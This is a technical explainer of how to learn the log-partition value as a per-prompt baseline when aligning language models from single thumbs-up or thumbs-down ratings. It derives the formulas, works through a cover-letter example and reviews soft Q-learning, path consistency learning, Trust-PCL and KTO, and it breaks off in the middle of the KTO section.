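# Learning the log-partition function as a value baseline for aligning language models from single rated responses

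## Why one rated response leaves an unknown normalizer

Alignment training adjusts a language model so that its responses suit the people who use it. Many methods learn from comparisons, in which a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Everyday chatbot use usually produces only one response to each prompt, with one rating, such as a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. These single-response data are easier to gather, but how far training on them should raise or lower a response's probability depends on the log-partition value, a number that differs from prompt to prompt and is missing from the data. Training on comparisons avoids this problem. One way to address it for single responses is to train a second neural network, called a value network, to predict the number from the prompt, and to subtract the prediction from the rating as a baseline.

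### Where the ratings come from

A comparison needs two responses to the same prompt, which ordinary conversations rarely provide. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, point out that companies generally pay raters to make comparisons, whereas users can click thumbs-up or thumbs-down in passing and on a much larger scale. They also expect comparisons to get harder as models improve, because telling two strong responses apart takes more effort than telling a good one from a bad one. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, also consider absolute feedback on a rating scale easier to collect than comparisons.

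Ratings are plentiful because these systems get so much traffic, even though most users never click. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of developers' conversations with the coding assistant Cider Chat, counted thumbs on only about 200 turns, or 0.6% of them. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta found that about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages received a heart emoji. They still built a dataset of one million examples, counting a message without a heart as a negative and raising the share of positives to 10%.

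The raters also do not represent all users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used thumbs ratings that users gave to Anthropic's assistant Claude, with 42,857 rated samples each for October and November 2024 (presumably fixed-size samples from a longer log). About three quarters were thumbs-up. According to the study, people who rate are a self-selected group whose conversations may differ from typical ones.

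Han and colleagues used their log to train a reward model, which predicts the rating of any response, and then ran reinforcement learning on new responses from the language model. Training directly on the logged responses would avoid the extra model and the new sampling. The obstacle becomes clear when we write down the training objective.

### The objective

Let $x$ be a prompt and $y$ a complete response. The policy $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed model, usually the one that training starts from. The reward $r(x,y)$ measures the quality of the response, and here it is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. The sampling policy $\mu$ is the distribution that produced the logged responses. It may be the reference policy, an older model or a mixture of several models.

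The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The quantity inside the average, the log-ratio, is positive for a response that the policy has made more likely and negative for one it has made less likely. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

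Training then maximises, on average over prompts, the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The temperature $\tau>0$ sets the weight of the penalty (many papers write $\beta$). A small $\tau$ lets the policy move far.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy among responses on which a learned reward model is accurate, and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. When ratings are 0 or 1, the penalty also ensures that each $\tau$ has a single best distribution, as Dymetman (2026) explains in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. Without the penalty, a model that always repeats one approved answer scores as well as a model that spreads its probability over all the approved answers.

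### The best policy in closed form

That best distribution has an explicit formula. Take one prompt and write the objective as a single average:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]
=-\tau\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}}\right].$$

The right-hand side looks like a KL divergence, except that the denominator is not a probability distribution. Its sum over all responses is

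$$Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{r(x,y)/\tau}\right],$$

the partition function, which in general differs from one. Dividing by $Z(x)$ turns the denominator into a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}}{Z(x)}.$$

The objective becomes

$$J(\pi)=\tau\log Z(x)-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

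Only the last term depends on $\pi$. By Gibbs' inequality, a KL divergence is zero when its two arguments are equal and positive otherwise, so the unique maximum is at $\pi=\pi^*$. Rafailov and colleagues derive the optimum this way, and Dymetman states the last identity in the same form.

The log-partition value is $V^*(x)=\tau\log Z(x)$. With it the optimal policy reads

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)-V^*(x)}{\tau}\right),$$

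and taking logarithms gives

$$r(x,y)-V^*(x)=\tau\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

So $V^*(x)$ is the break-even reward for the prompt. Training should make a response more likely if its reward exceeds $V^*(x)$ and less likely if it falls short, and the size of the gap determines the size of the change. The equation is attractive for logged data because it holds for every response $y$ that the reference policy can produce, whether or not $y$ was sampled from the current policy.

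### Two responses cancel the value, one does not

Suppose the data hold two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to the same prompt. Write the equation for each and subtract:

$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=\tau\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\tau\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}.$$

The value has gone, because it depends on the prompt alone. Three well-known methods rest on this subtraction.

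- Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, assumes that the chance of a rater preferring $y_1$ is a logistic function of the reward difference, replaces that difference with the right-hand side, and fits the policy to recorded preferences.
- Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), from Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, drops the logistic assumption and fits the difference of log-ratios to the recorded preference with a squared loss.
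- REBEL, from Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, fits the difference of log-ratios to the difference of numerical rewards, with the policy from the previous round as the reference.

Gao and colleagues begin with the squared error of the equation for one response. This error contains $Z(x)$, which they note is hard to approximate, so they use a second response to remove it.

With one response there is nothing to subtract. Put a trainable policy $\pi$ and a candidate baseline $V(x)$ into the equation, and the mismatch is the residual

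$$r(x,y)-V(x)-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

At the exact solution, the reward for every response equals the baseline plus the scaled log-ratio. But a single logged rating gives only one equation for two unknowns, the baseline and the log-ratio. A high baseline with a small increase in probability fits a thumbs-up as well as a low baseline with a large increase. In principle, the baseline can be determined, because the optimal policy's probabilities sum to one only when the baseline is $V^*(x)$. Using this requirement directly, however, would take the rewards of all the responses the reference policy might give, and the log contains only one.

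Comparisons avoid the unknown normalizer because they carry no information about a prompt's general reward level. If every response to a prompt earned an extra half point, the differences between responses would stay the same. $V^*(x)$ would also rise by half a point, so the optimal policy would not change. Rafailov and colleagues prove this for any shift that depends only on the prompt. A single rating combines the general level with the merit of the response, and subtracting $V^*(x)$ removes that level.

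### What the log-partition value measures

In the identity for $J$, the divergence is zero at $\pi=\pi^*$, so $J$ equals $V^*(x)$ there. $V^*(x)$ is therefore the highest penalised reward any policy can reach on the prompt, which is why the literature also calls it the soft value or the optimal value.

The value $V^*(x)$ lies between the reference policy's mean reward and the best reward among the responses that policy can produce. It is at least the mean because the reference policy earns that much and pays no penalty. It is at most the best reward because no policy can earn more and the penalty never adds anything. Where it lies between these bounds depends on the temperature $\tau$. When $\tau$ is large, $e^{r/\tau}$ is close to $1+r/\tau$, and $\tau\log Z(x)$ tends to the mean. When $\tau$ is small, the largest rewards dominate the average inside $Z(x)$, and the value tends to the best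 reachable reward. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, note the same limits for an estimate of $V^*(x)$ from a group of sampled responses, which tends to the group's average reward when $\tau$ is large and its highest reward when $\tau$ is small.

The wording of the responses does not matter here except through their rewards. As Matrenok and colleagues observe, $Z(x)$ depends only on how rewards are distributed when the reference policy answers the prompt. For ratings of 0 or 1 a single number describes that distribution: the success rate $p$, the probability that a response from the reference policy earns a 1. Failures contribute $e^0=1$ and successes contribute $e^{1/\tau}$, so

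$$V^*(x)=\tau\log\left(1-p+p\,e^{1/\tau}\right).$$

Dymetman derives this partition function along with the success rate of the optimal policy,

$$p^*=\frac{p\,e^{1/\tau}}{1-p+p\,e^{1/\tau}}.$$

The optimal policy multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\tau}$. The formula for $Z(x)$ also appears in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026), as the simplest case ($k = 1$) of an objective that rewards at least one success in $k$ attempts. For $k > 1$, the formula is no longer as simple, because $Z(x)$ depends on the optimal policy's success rate, which is unknown.

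The 0/1 formula assumes that each response has a definite rating. Users disagree about the same response, and if $r(x,y)$ is their average rating, the formula overstates $V^*(x)$ somewhat. The example below ignores this disagreement.

### A running example

Someone asks a chatbot for a cover letter. One in five of the letters that the reference policy writes would earn a thumbs-up, so $p=0.2$, and the temperature is $\tau=0.5$. Then $e^{1/\tau}=e^2\approx7.39$, and

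$$Z=0.8+0.2\times7.39\approx2.28,\qquad V^*=0.5\times\log 2.28\approx0.41.$$

The optimal policy succeeds with probability $1.48/2.28$, or about 65% of the time, up from 20% under the reference. Its KL divergence from the reference is about 0.47. The expected reward of 0.65 minus the penalty of $0.5\times0.47$ is about 0.41, which matches $0.5\log 2.28$.

A thumbs-up is 0.59 above the baseline, so the optimal policy makes a letter that receives one $e^{0.59/0.5}\approx3.24$ times as likely as before. A thumbs-down is 0.41 below the baseline, so the letter's probability falls to 0.44 times its old value. With two letters, one of each kind, the difference between 0.59 and −0.41 is the reward difference of 1, and the baseline of 0.41 cancels. With only one letter, the baseline can't simply be left out, because every letter with a thumbs-up would then become 7.39 times as likely while those with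 a thumbs-down kept their old probability, and the probabilities would add up to 2.28 instead of 1.

Other prompts at the same temperature call for quite different changes in response to the same click.

| Success rate $p$ under the reference | $V^*$ | Success rate of the optimal policy | Probability after a thumbs-up, as a multiple | Probability after a thumbs-down, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
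| 0.05 | 0.14 | 28% | 5.60 | 0.76 |
| 0.20 | 0.41 | 65% | 3.24 | 0.44 |
| 0.50 | 0.72 | 88% | 1.76 | 0.24 |
| 0.80 | 0.91 | 97% | 1.21 | 0.16 |

A thumbs-up on a hard prompt is rare, so it warrants a large update toward that response. On an easy prompt, the reference policy would probably have received a thumbs-up anyway, so a thumbs-down is more informative.

The overall share of thumbs-up in a log can't replace $p$, because different success rates per prompt can produce the same share. For example, two logs could both have a share of 75%, roughly the figure for the Claude ratings. We assume for now that the reference policy wrote the responses and that every response got a rating. In the first log, each prompt has a success rate of 0.75, so $V^*$ is about 0.88 everywhere, and a thumbs-down should cut a response's probability to 0.17 of its old level. In the second, three quarters of the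 prompts always succeed and the rest always fail, so $V^*$ is 1 on the former and 0 on the latter, every rating equals its baseline, and the optimal policy is the reference policy.

Someone who can still run the reference policy can also estimate $V^*(x)$ by sampling, because $Z(x)$ is an average over reference responses. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025) do this in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, sampling and scoring several responses for each prompt. This requires a way to score new responses, such as checking a mathematical answer. With only a log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, there is no such way to score them, because the user who asked for the cover letter saw one letter and isn't there to rate others. The other options are to assume something about the baseline, as Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) does by sharing one across a batch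 of prompts, or to learn it from the prompts, as Richemond and colleagues do in Direct Reward Optimisation.

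## Soft Q-learning and path consistency learning, up to 2021

The idea of fitting $V^*(x)$ with a neural network comes from reinforcement learning. In 2017, researchers working on games and simulated robots trained networks to predict the same log-partition quantity, which they called the soft value. One of their methods, path consistency learning, trains a policy and a value function together to satisfy one equation along recorded behaviour. For a prompt with one response and one rating, its loss is the square of the residual $r-V(x)-\tau\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

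### How a log-sum-exp became a value

At each step $t$, an agent observes a state $s_t$, picks an action $a_t$ with probability $\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$, receives a reward $r_t$ and moves to the next state. Its return is the sum of the rewards from some step onward, with a reward $k$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. One run from start to finish is an episode. When a language model writes, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). The model appends the token to the text, so the state and action fully determine the next state $s'$, and the equations below assume this. The reward usually arrives only at the end.

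The value of a state is the highest expected return an agent can get from there. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

$$V(s)=\max_a\left[r(s,a)+\gamma V(s')\right].$$

The quantity in brackets is the action value $Q(s,a)$, which Q-learning methods train a network to predict. An agent that follows these values always takes the action with the highest value.

Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning adds a bonus for randomness, which keeps the agent trying alternatives. In every state the agent earns $\tau$ times the entropy of its policy, $-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which is larger the more evenly the policy spreads its probability. Finding the best policy in a state is then the same maximisation as in the previous section, with $Q$ in place of the reward and no reference policy. The solution has the same shape:

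$$V^*(s)=\tau\log\sum_a e^{Q^*(s,a)/\tau},\qquad Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma V^*(s'),$$

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\exp\left(\frac{Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)}{\tau}\right).$$

The first line is the soft Bellman equation. Its log-sum-exp replaces the maximum in the ordinary Bellman equation and approaches that maximum as $\tau$ goes to zero. Like $V^*(x)$ in the previous section, the log-sum-exp is the best any policy can achieve, here including entropy bonuses, which is why a normalizing constant came to be called a value.

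With two actions of values 1 and 0 and $\tau=0.5$, the soft value is 1.06, slightly above the value of the better action, because it includes an entropy bonus. Replacing the bonus with a KL penalty toward a uniform reference policy gives 0.72. The two soft values differ by $\tau$ times the logarithm of the number of actions, which doesn't change the best choice between the two actions.

The mathematics is older than its use with neural networks. In *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017) credit work on control by Hilbert Kappen and Emanuel Todorov in the 2000s, and work by Brian Ziebart, whose 2010 thesis proves the soft Bellman equation. Todorov penalized a controller according to the KL divergence of the system's controlled behaviour from its passive behaviour. Without discounting, exponentiating the soft Bellman equation then gives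 a linear equation for $e^{V^*/\tau}$, the partition function. If there are few enough states to list, linear algebra solves this equation exactly. Ziebart and co-workers used the maximum-entropy framework to infer rewards from observed behaviour.

### Soft Q-learning

Haarnoja and colleagues brought the soft Bellman equation to deep networks. Their method, soft Q-learning, trains an action-value network $Q_\theta$ with the squared error

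$$\tfrac12\left(r(s,a)+\gamma\bar V(s')-Q_\theta(s,a)\right)^2,$$

where $\bar V$ is the soft value computed from a delayed copy of the network. The action may come from any source, because the target depends only on what followed it. Their simulated robots had continuous actions, so the sum over actions became an integral. They estimated it by sampling actions, and trained another network to draw actions from the policy.

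In one test, a swimming snake earned reward for speed in either direction, with a larger reward beyond a finish line ahead of it. The snake ended up swimming forward in every soft Q-learning run and in 80% of runs with DDPG, a method that learns a deterministic policy. In a maze, a four-legged robot found the open passage in every soft Q-learning run and in 60% of DDPG runs.

Each target in the squared error contains the network's own estimate for the next state, a practice known as bootstrapping. This is a weakness for text because, if the only reward comes at the end of a long episode, its effect has to pass back one step at a time through estimates that are still wrong.

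### The link to policy gradients

Policy gradient methods sample actions from the current policy and raise the probability of those that earn more than a baseline. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, showed that soft Q-learning does the same thing on average. They used a KL penalty toward a reference policy, as alignment training does, and began with a single decision. Any estimate $q(a)$ of the rewards defines a policy, and splits into a normalizer and a log-ratio:

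$$q(a)=v+\tau\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)},\qquad v=\tau\log\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{q(a)/\tau}\right].$$

Substituting this into the squared error $\tfrac12(r-q(a))^2$ gives

$$\tfrac12\left(r-v-\tau\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}\right)^2,$$

which is already the squared residual for a single rated response. With actions drawn from $\pi$ itself, and the sampling distribution held fixed while differentiating, the average gradient of this loss is

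$$-\tau\,\nabla J(\pi)+\left(v-J(\pi)\right)\nabla v.$$

$J(\pi)$ is the expected reward minus the KL penalty. A descent step therefore increases $J$ through the first term and moves $v$ toward the policy's current $J$ through the second. Schulman and colleagues extend the result to many steps. The argument requires actions sampled from the current policy, so it doesn't by itself justify training on logged data.

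The derivation also fixes the weight of the value error relative to the policy term at $1/\tau$. Schulman and colleagues used $\tau=0.01$ on Atari video games, which makes the weight 100 rather than their usual 0.5. A weight of 100 made both soft Q-learning and the policy gradient method unstable. When both used 0.5, their learning curves almost coincided in most games.

### Path consistency

Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, took the formula for the optimal policy, substituted $r+\gamma V^*(s')$ for $Q^*$, and took logarithms:

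$$V^*(s)-\gamma V^*(s')=r(s,a)-\tau\log\pi^*(a\mid s).$$

This one-step condition holds for every action. A bad action leads to less reward, but the optimal policy also gives it a low probability, so the term $-\tau\log\pi^*$ is larger and makes up the difference exactly. The ordinary Bellman equation has no such term, so its two sides don't match after a suboptimal action. Nachum and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy and a value function that satisfy the condition for all states and actions must be the optimal ones.

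The multi-step condition follows by addition. Write the one-step condition for $d$ consecutive steps, multiply the equation for step $i$ by $\gamma^i$, and add them up. Each intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, which leaves

$$V^*(s_0)-\gamma^dV^*(s_d)=\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\gamma^i\left[r_i-\tau\log\pi^*(a_i\mid s_i)\right].$$

Path consistency learning (PCL) puts a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ and a value network $V_\phi$ into this equation and measures the mismatch,

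$$C=-V_\phi(s_0)+\gamma^dV_\phi(s_d)+\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\gamma^i\left[r_i-\tau\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)\right].$$

The loss is $\tfrac12C^2$, summed over recorded paths. Gradient descent gives one update for each network:

$$\Delta\theta=\eta_\pi\,C\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\gamma^i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i),$$

$$\Delta\phi=\eta_V\,C\left(\nabla_\phi V_\phi(s_0)-\gamma^d\,\nabla_\phi V_\phi(s_d)\right).$$

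Here $\eta_\pi$ and $\eta_V$ are learning rates, and $\eta_\pi$ absorbs a factor of $\tau$. If a path is better than the networks predict, $C$ is positive. The first update then makes the path's actions more likely, and the second raises the estimated value of its first state and lowers that of its last. As the actions become more likely, $-\tau\log\pi_\theta$ shrinks and $C$ falls toward zero, so the updates stop at a particular probability.

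The loss can use paths from any source because the condition constrains each action separately. In a standard actor-critic method, which trains a policy and a value network side by side, the value is an average over what the current policy does. It changes whenever the policy changes, so estimates from old data are wrong. $V^*$ depends only on the problem, so it stays the same as the policy changes. The source of the data affects only how much weight each equation gets, and this weighting doesn't change the solution if the networks can satisfy all the equations and the data cover all the actions. Real networks and logs don't fully meet either requirement, so the source still matters in practice.

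Nachum and colleagues mention a further bias that arises when an action can lead to several next states. The average of $C^2$ then also includes the variance of $V_\phi(s_d)$ over those states, so training can reduce the loss by making the value network's outputs for them more similar. Text generation doesn't have this problem, because the current text and the chosen token fully determine the next state.

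### What the experiments covered

Nachum and colleagues tested PCL on small problems. In the first, an agent descended a binary tree 20 levels deep with random rewards on the branches, scaled so that the best path earned 20. In the others, an agent read characters from a grid and wrote an output. These tasks included copying a sequence, removing duplicates, and adding two or three numbers in base three. The hardest version of addition omitted the built-in progression from easy to difficult cases.

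The experiments compared PCL with A3C, a widely used actor-critic method, and with a Q-learning method that replays its most informative experience more often. The paper gives learning curves but no table of scores. Each curve averages five training runs (ten for the tree task) after a search for good settings. PCL and A3C were hard to tell apart on copying and reversing. PCL did better than A3C on the tree task and on removing duplicates, and its lead was larger on addition. The Q-learning method did worse than PCL on every task.

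In an experiment more relevant to logged data, Nachum and colleagues added ten expert demonstrations to the replay buffer, while each training batch held 400 episodes. This greatly improved performance on the hardest tasks, with no correction for the demonstrations having come from another agent. PCL still collected fresh experience throughout, so none of these experiments shows that it can learn from a fixed log alone.

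### One model for both policy and value

The policy and the value both follow from $Q^*$, so one network can supply both. In Unified PCL, Nachum and colleagues train a single action-value network $Q_\rho$ and compute

$$V_\rho(s)=\tau\log\sum_a e^{Q_\rho(s,a)/\tau},\qquad \pi_\rho(a\mid s)=\exp\left(\frac{Q_\rho(s,a)-V_\rho(s)}{\tau}\right).$$

Unified PCL uses the same loss as PCL, although separate learning rates for the gradients through the value and the policy proved useful. With one-step paths, it becomes a form of soft Q-learning. It did slightly worse than PCL on the simpler tasks and as well or better on the harder ones.

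The variant needs a sum over all actions. A language model already computes such a sum over its vocabulary for every token. But if the action is a whole response, the sum runs over every possible response, so computing $V_\rho$ is as hard as computing $Z(x)$. A separate value network avoids the sum.

### Trust-PCL: a reference policy in place of entropy

The entropy bonus pulls the policy toward uniform randomness. In a follow-up, Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Trust-PCL*, added a penalty on the KL divergence from a reference policy, and many of their best results used no entropy bonus at all. In that case the path condition becomes

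$$V^*(s_0)-\gamma^dV^*(s_d)=\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\gamma^i\left[r_i-\tau\log\frac{\pi^*(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i\mid s_i)}\right],$$

where the log-ratio has replaced the log-probability.

The cover letter example from the previous section illustrates the condition, with $\tau=0.5$ and no discounting. Suppose the reference policy opens half its letters formally and half casually, and that 35% of the formal letters and 5% of the casual ones would get a thumbs-up. The overall rate is still 20%. The soft value is 0.59 after a formal opening and 0.14 after a casual one. Combining these with the soft Bellman equation gives 0.41 for the prompt, the same as before.

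For a casual letter that gets a thumbs-down, the value falls from 0.41 to 0.14 at the opening, so the optimal policy multiplies the probability of a casual opening by $e^{-0.27/0.5}\approx0.58$. Over the rest of the letter, the value falls from 0.14 to a final reward of 0, so the policy multiplies the probability of the rest by 0.76. The product is 0.44, the same factor that the whole-letter formula gave for a thumbs-down.

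Trust-PCL keeps the policy close to a reference policy to prevent sudden changes. The reference is a trailing average of the policy's own past weights, roughly 100 updates old, whereas alignment training normally uses a fixed reference. Nachum and colleagues found that training became less stable as they loosened the constraint, and concluded that plain PCL would fail on their tasks.

In most of these tasks, a simulated robot learned to move. The comparison method was TRPO, which also limits each change to the policy but needs fresh data for every update. The scores are the best average rewards within the first 10 million steps.

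| Task | Trust-PCL | TRPO |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 7,057 | 4,344 |
| Swimmer | 297 | 288 |
| Hopper | 3,805 | 3,517 |
| Walker2d | 5,027 | 2,838 |
| Ant | 6,104 | 4,348 |

Nachum and colleagues implemented TRPO themselves for the comparison. An outside implementation of TRPO scored 6,029 on Walker2d, higher than Trust-PCL, so the margins in the table are less certain than they appear. The benefit of reusing old data is clearer. When Trust-PCL relied mainly on recent experience, it still reached good scores but needed far more steps.

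Two practical details also apply to language models. Training the value network at least as fast as the policy helped, sometimes with several value updates for each policy update. The robots' policies were simple Gaussian distributions over actions and could not satisfy all the path conditions at once, so Nachum and colleagues replaced the squared loss with one that grows more slowly for large residuals.

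They also directly estimated a partition function for whole episodes. For total reward $R$, it is the reference policy's average of $e^{R/\tau}$, the $Z$ of the previous section. They approximated it from the last 100 episodes, computed the optimal policy's divergence from the reference at different temperatures, and chose the $\tau$ that gave the divergence they wanted. For the cover letter, a target divergence of 0.47 would recover $\tau=0.5$.

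### A whole response as one action

To get from paths to single rated responses, start with the Trust-PCL mismatch for a path of $d$ steps:

$$C=-V(s_0)+\gamma^dV(s_d)+\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\gamma^i\left[r_i-\tau\log\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i\mid s_i)}\right].$$

Let the first state be the prompt, $s_0=x$, and let the only action be the complete response, $a_0=y$. Then $d=1$ and the sum has a single term:

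$$C=-V(x)+\gamma V(s_1)+r(x,y)-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The episode ends with the response. No reward can follow, so $V(s_1)=0$, and the discount factor disappears with it:

$$C=r(x,y)-V(x)-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Squaring gives the loss, up to the factor of one half:

$$C^2=\left(r(x,y)-V(x)-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2.$$

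Richemond and colleagues later used this loss in Direct Reward Optimisation. Treating each token as an action gives the same loss if there is no discounting and the whole reward comes at the end, because the log-ratios of the tokens add up to the log-ratio of the response. The token view only adds paths that start or stop in the middle of a response, which need values for unfinished text.

One rated response isn't enough to determine the baseline for its prompt. The value network has to generalize from similar prompts, for example by using ratings of many people's cover letters to estimate the baseline for one person's cover letter prompt.

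Random ratings cause less trouble here than random next states do in longer paths. If users disagree about a response, the variation in their ratings adds a constant to the expected loss but doesn't move its minimum. The best-fitting $V$ does change during training, however. In the cover-letter example, with responses sampled from the reference policy, it is 0.2, the mean reward, while the policy still equals the reference, and rises to 0.41 once the policy is optimal.

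Replacing entropy with a reference policy matters more for whole responses than it did for robots. In *Path Consistency Learning in Tsallis Entropy Regularized MDPs*, Nachum, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2018) give a bound on the reward lost to an entropy bonus. For a single decision, the bound is $\tau$ times the logarithm of the number of actions. If the action is a whole 200-token text from a vocabulary of 50,000, the bound at $\tau=0.5$ exceeds 1,000, although the reward never exceeds 1. With a reference policy and ratings of 0 or 1, the corresponding bound is $\tau\log(1/p)$, which depends on the reference's success rate $p$ and not on how many bad texts exist. For the cover letter, this bound is 0.80 and the actual loss is 0.35.

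### The first use for text

Guo, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient (Soft) Q-Learning for Text Generation with Limited Good Data*, describe their work as the first to adapt soft Q-learning and path consistency to text generation. They used the single-model approach, treating the language model's logits (the scores it gives each possible next token before converting them into probabilities) as action values. The log-sum-exp of the logits then served as the value of the text so far.

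They trained small transformers, with three layers of 64 units, from scratch. The loss combined the one-step condition with a multi-step condition that ran from each token to the end of the text, where the reward arrived. Unlike the original PCL, they took the values from a delayed copy of the model and sent gradients only through the log-probabilities. The training texts came from datasets and from the model.

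In the main experiment, the model was given a sentence and had to write another that follows from it. The 50,000 training examples were deliberately poor, and a classifier gave over two fifths of them less than a 20% probability of being valid. The reward was the sum of a classifier's validity score, the log-likelihood of the written sentence under the language model GPT-2, and a measure of word overlap with the input. The log-likelihood term acts much like a KL penalty toward GPT-2, so GPT-2 played a role similar to that of a reference policy, although the method itself had none.

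| Training method | Outputs judged valid | Perplexity (lower is more fluent) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the data | 80.2% | 5.45 |
| GOLD-s, a policy gradient method on fixed data | 79.9% | 5.50 |
| Imitation combined with policy gradient | 94.1% | 6.31 |
| Soft Q-learning, one-step loss only | 94.8% | 214.42 |
| Soft Q-learning, both losses | 96.2% | 8.42 |

The model trained with only the one-step loss collapsed to writing a single token, which the classifier still accepted most of the time. Passing the final reward directly to every earlier token prevented this. The full method had the highest validity but lost some fluency.

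A second experiment compared training on fixed text with and without the model's own samples. The model wrote short prompts to steer a small version of GPT-2 toward one of seven topics. With prompts of up to five tokens, imitating the fixed data gave an average topic accuracy of 32.7%, while soft Q-learning, which also used rewards, gave 44.5% on the same data. Adding the model's own samples produced a larger gain, to 60.8%. The policy gradient method reached 64.3% at that length but fell behind with prompts of up to 10 or 15 tokens. Guo and colleagues could score the model's samples automatically, which isn't possible with only a log of users' ratings.

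Soft Q-learning also worked on clean data without first being trained by imitation. On a standard task of turning structured facts into sentences, it scored 41.70 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written text. Imitation scored 41.75, and policy gradient training from scratch scored zero.

Guo and colleagues report that fine-tuning an imitation-trained model with this method was harder, and suspect a mismatch between the two objectives. One likely source of the mismatch is the overall level of the logits. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the token probabilities unchanged, so imitation training does not determine that constant. But the constant shifts the log-sum-exp by the same amount, so a pretrained model starts with arbitrary value estimates. With a separate value network, the policy enters the loss only through its probabilities, so the constant has no effect.

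## Thumbs-up and thumbs-down training with a shared baseline, early 2024

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) and Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), both from early 2024, train a language model directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Both compare a response's log-ratio with one number shared by many prompts, rather than fitting a value for each prompt. This baseline is right only if $V^*(x)$ is the same for all of those prompts. Most of the early experiments used converted comparison data, in which $V^*(x)$ hardly differs between prompts, so they provide little evidence of how well the methods work on a real log of ratings.

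### KTO's loss

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, started from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes. According to the theory, people see an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and usually feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. In KTO the outcome is the log-ratio $\ell(x,y)$, and the loss is the average of $\lambda_y-v(x,y)$ over the data, where

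$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\tau(\ell(x,y)-z_0)\big) & \text{after a thumbs-up,}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\tau(z_0-\ell(x,y))\big) & \text{after a thumbs-down.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero, and $z_0$ is the reference point. The weight $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ for desirable responses and $\lambda_U$ for undesirable ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues call $v$ the "value function", a term from prospect theory for the subjective worth of an outcome to a person. $v$ is different from $V^*(x)$, and KTO has no value network.

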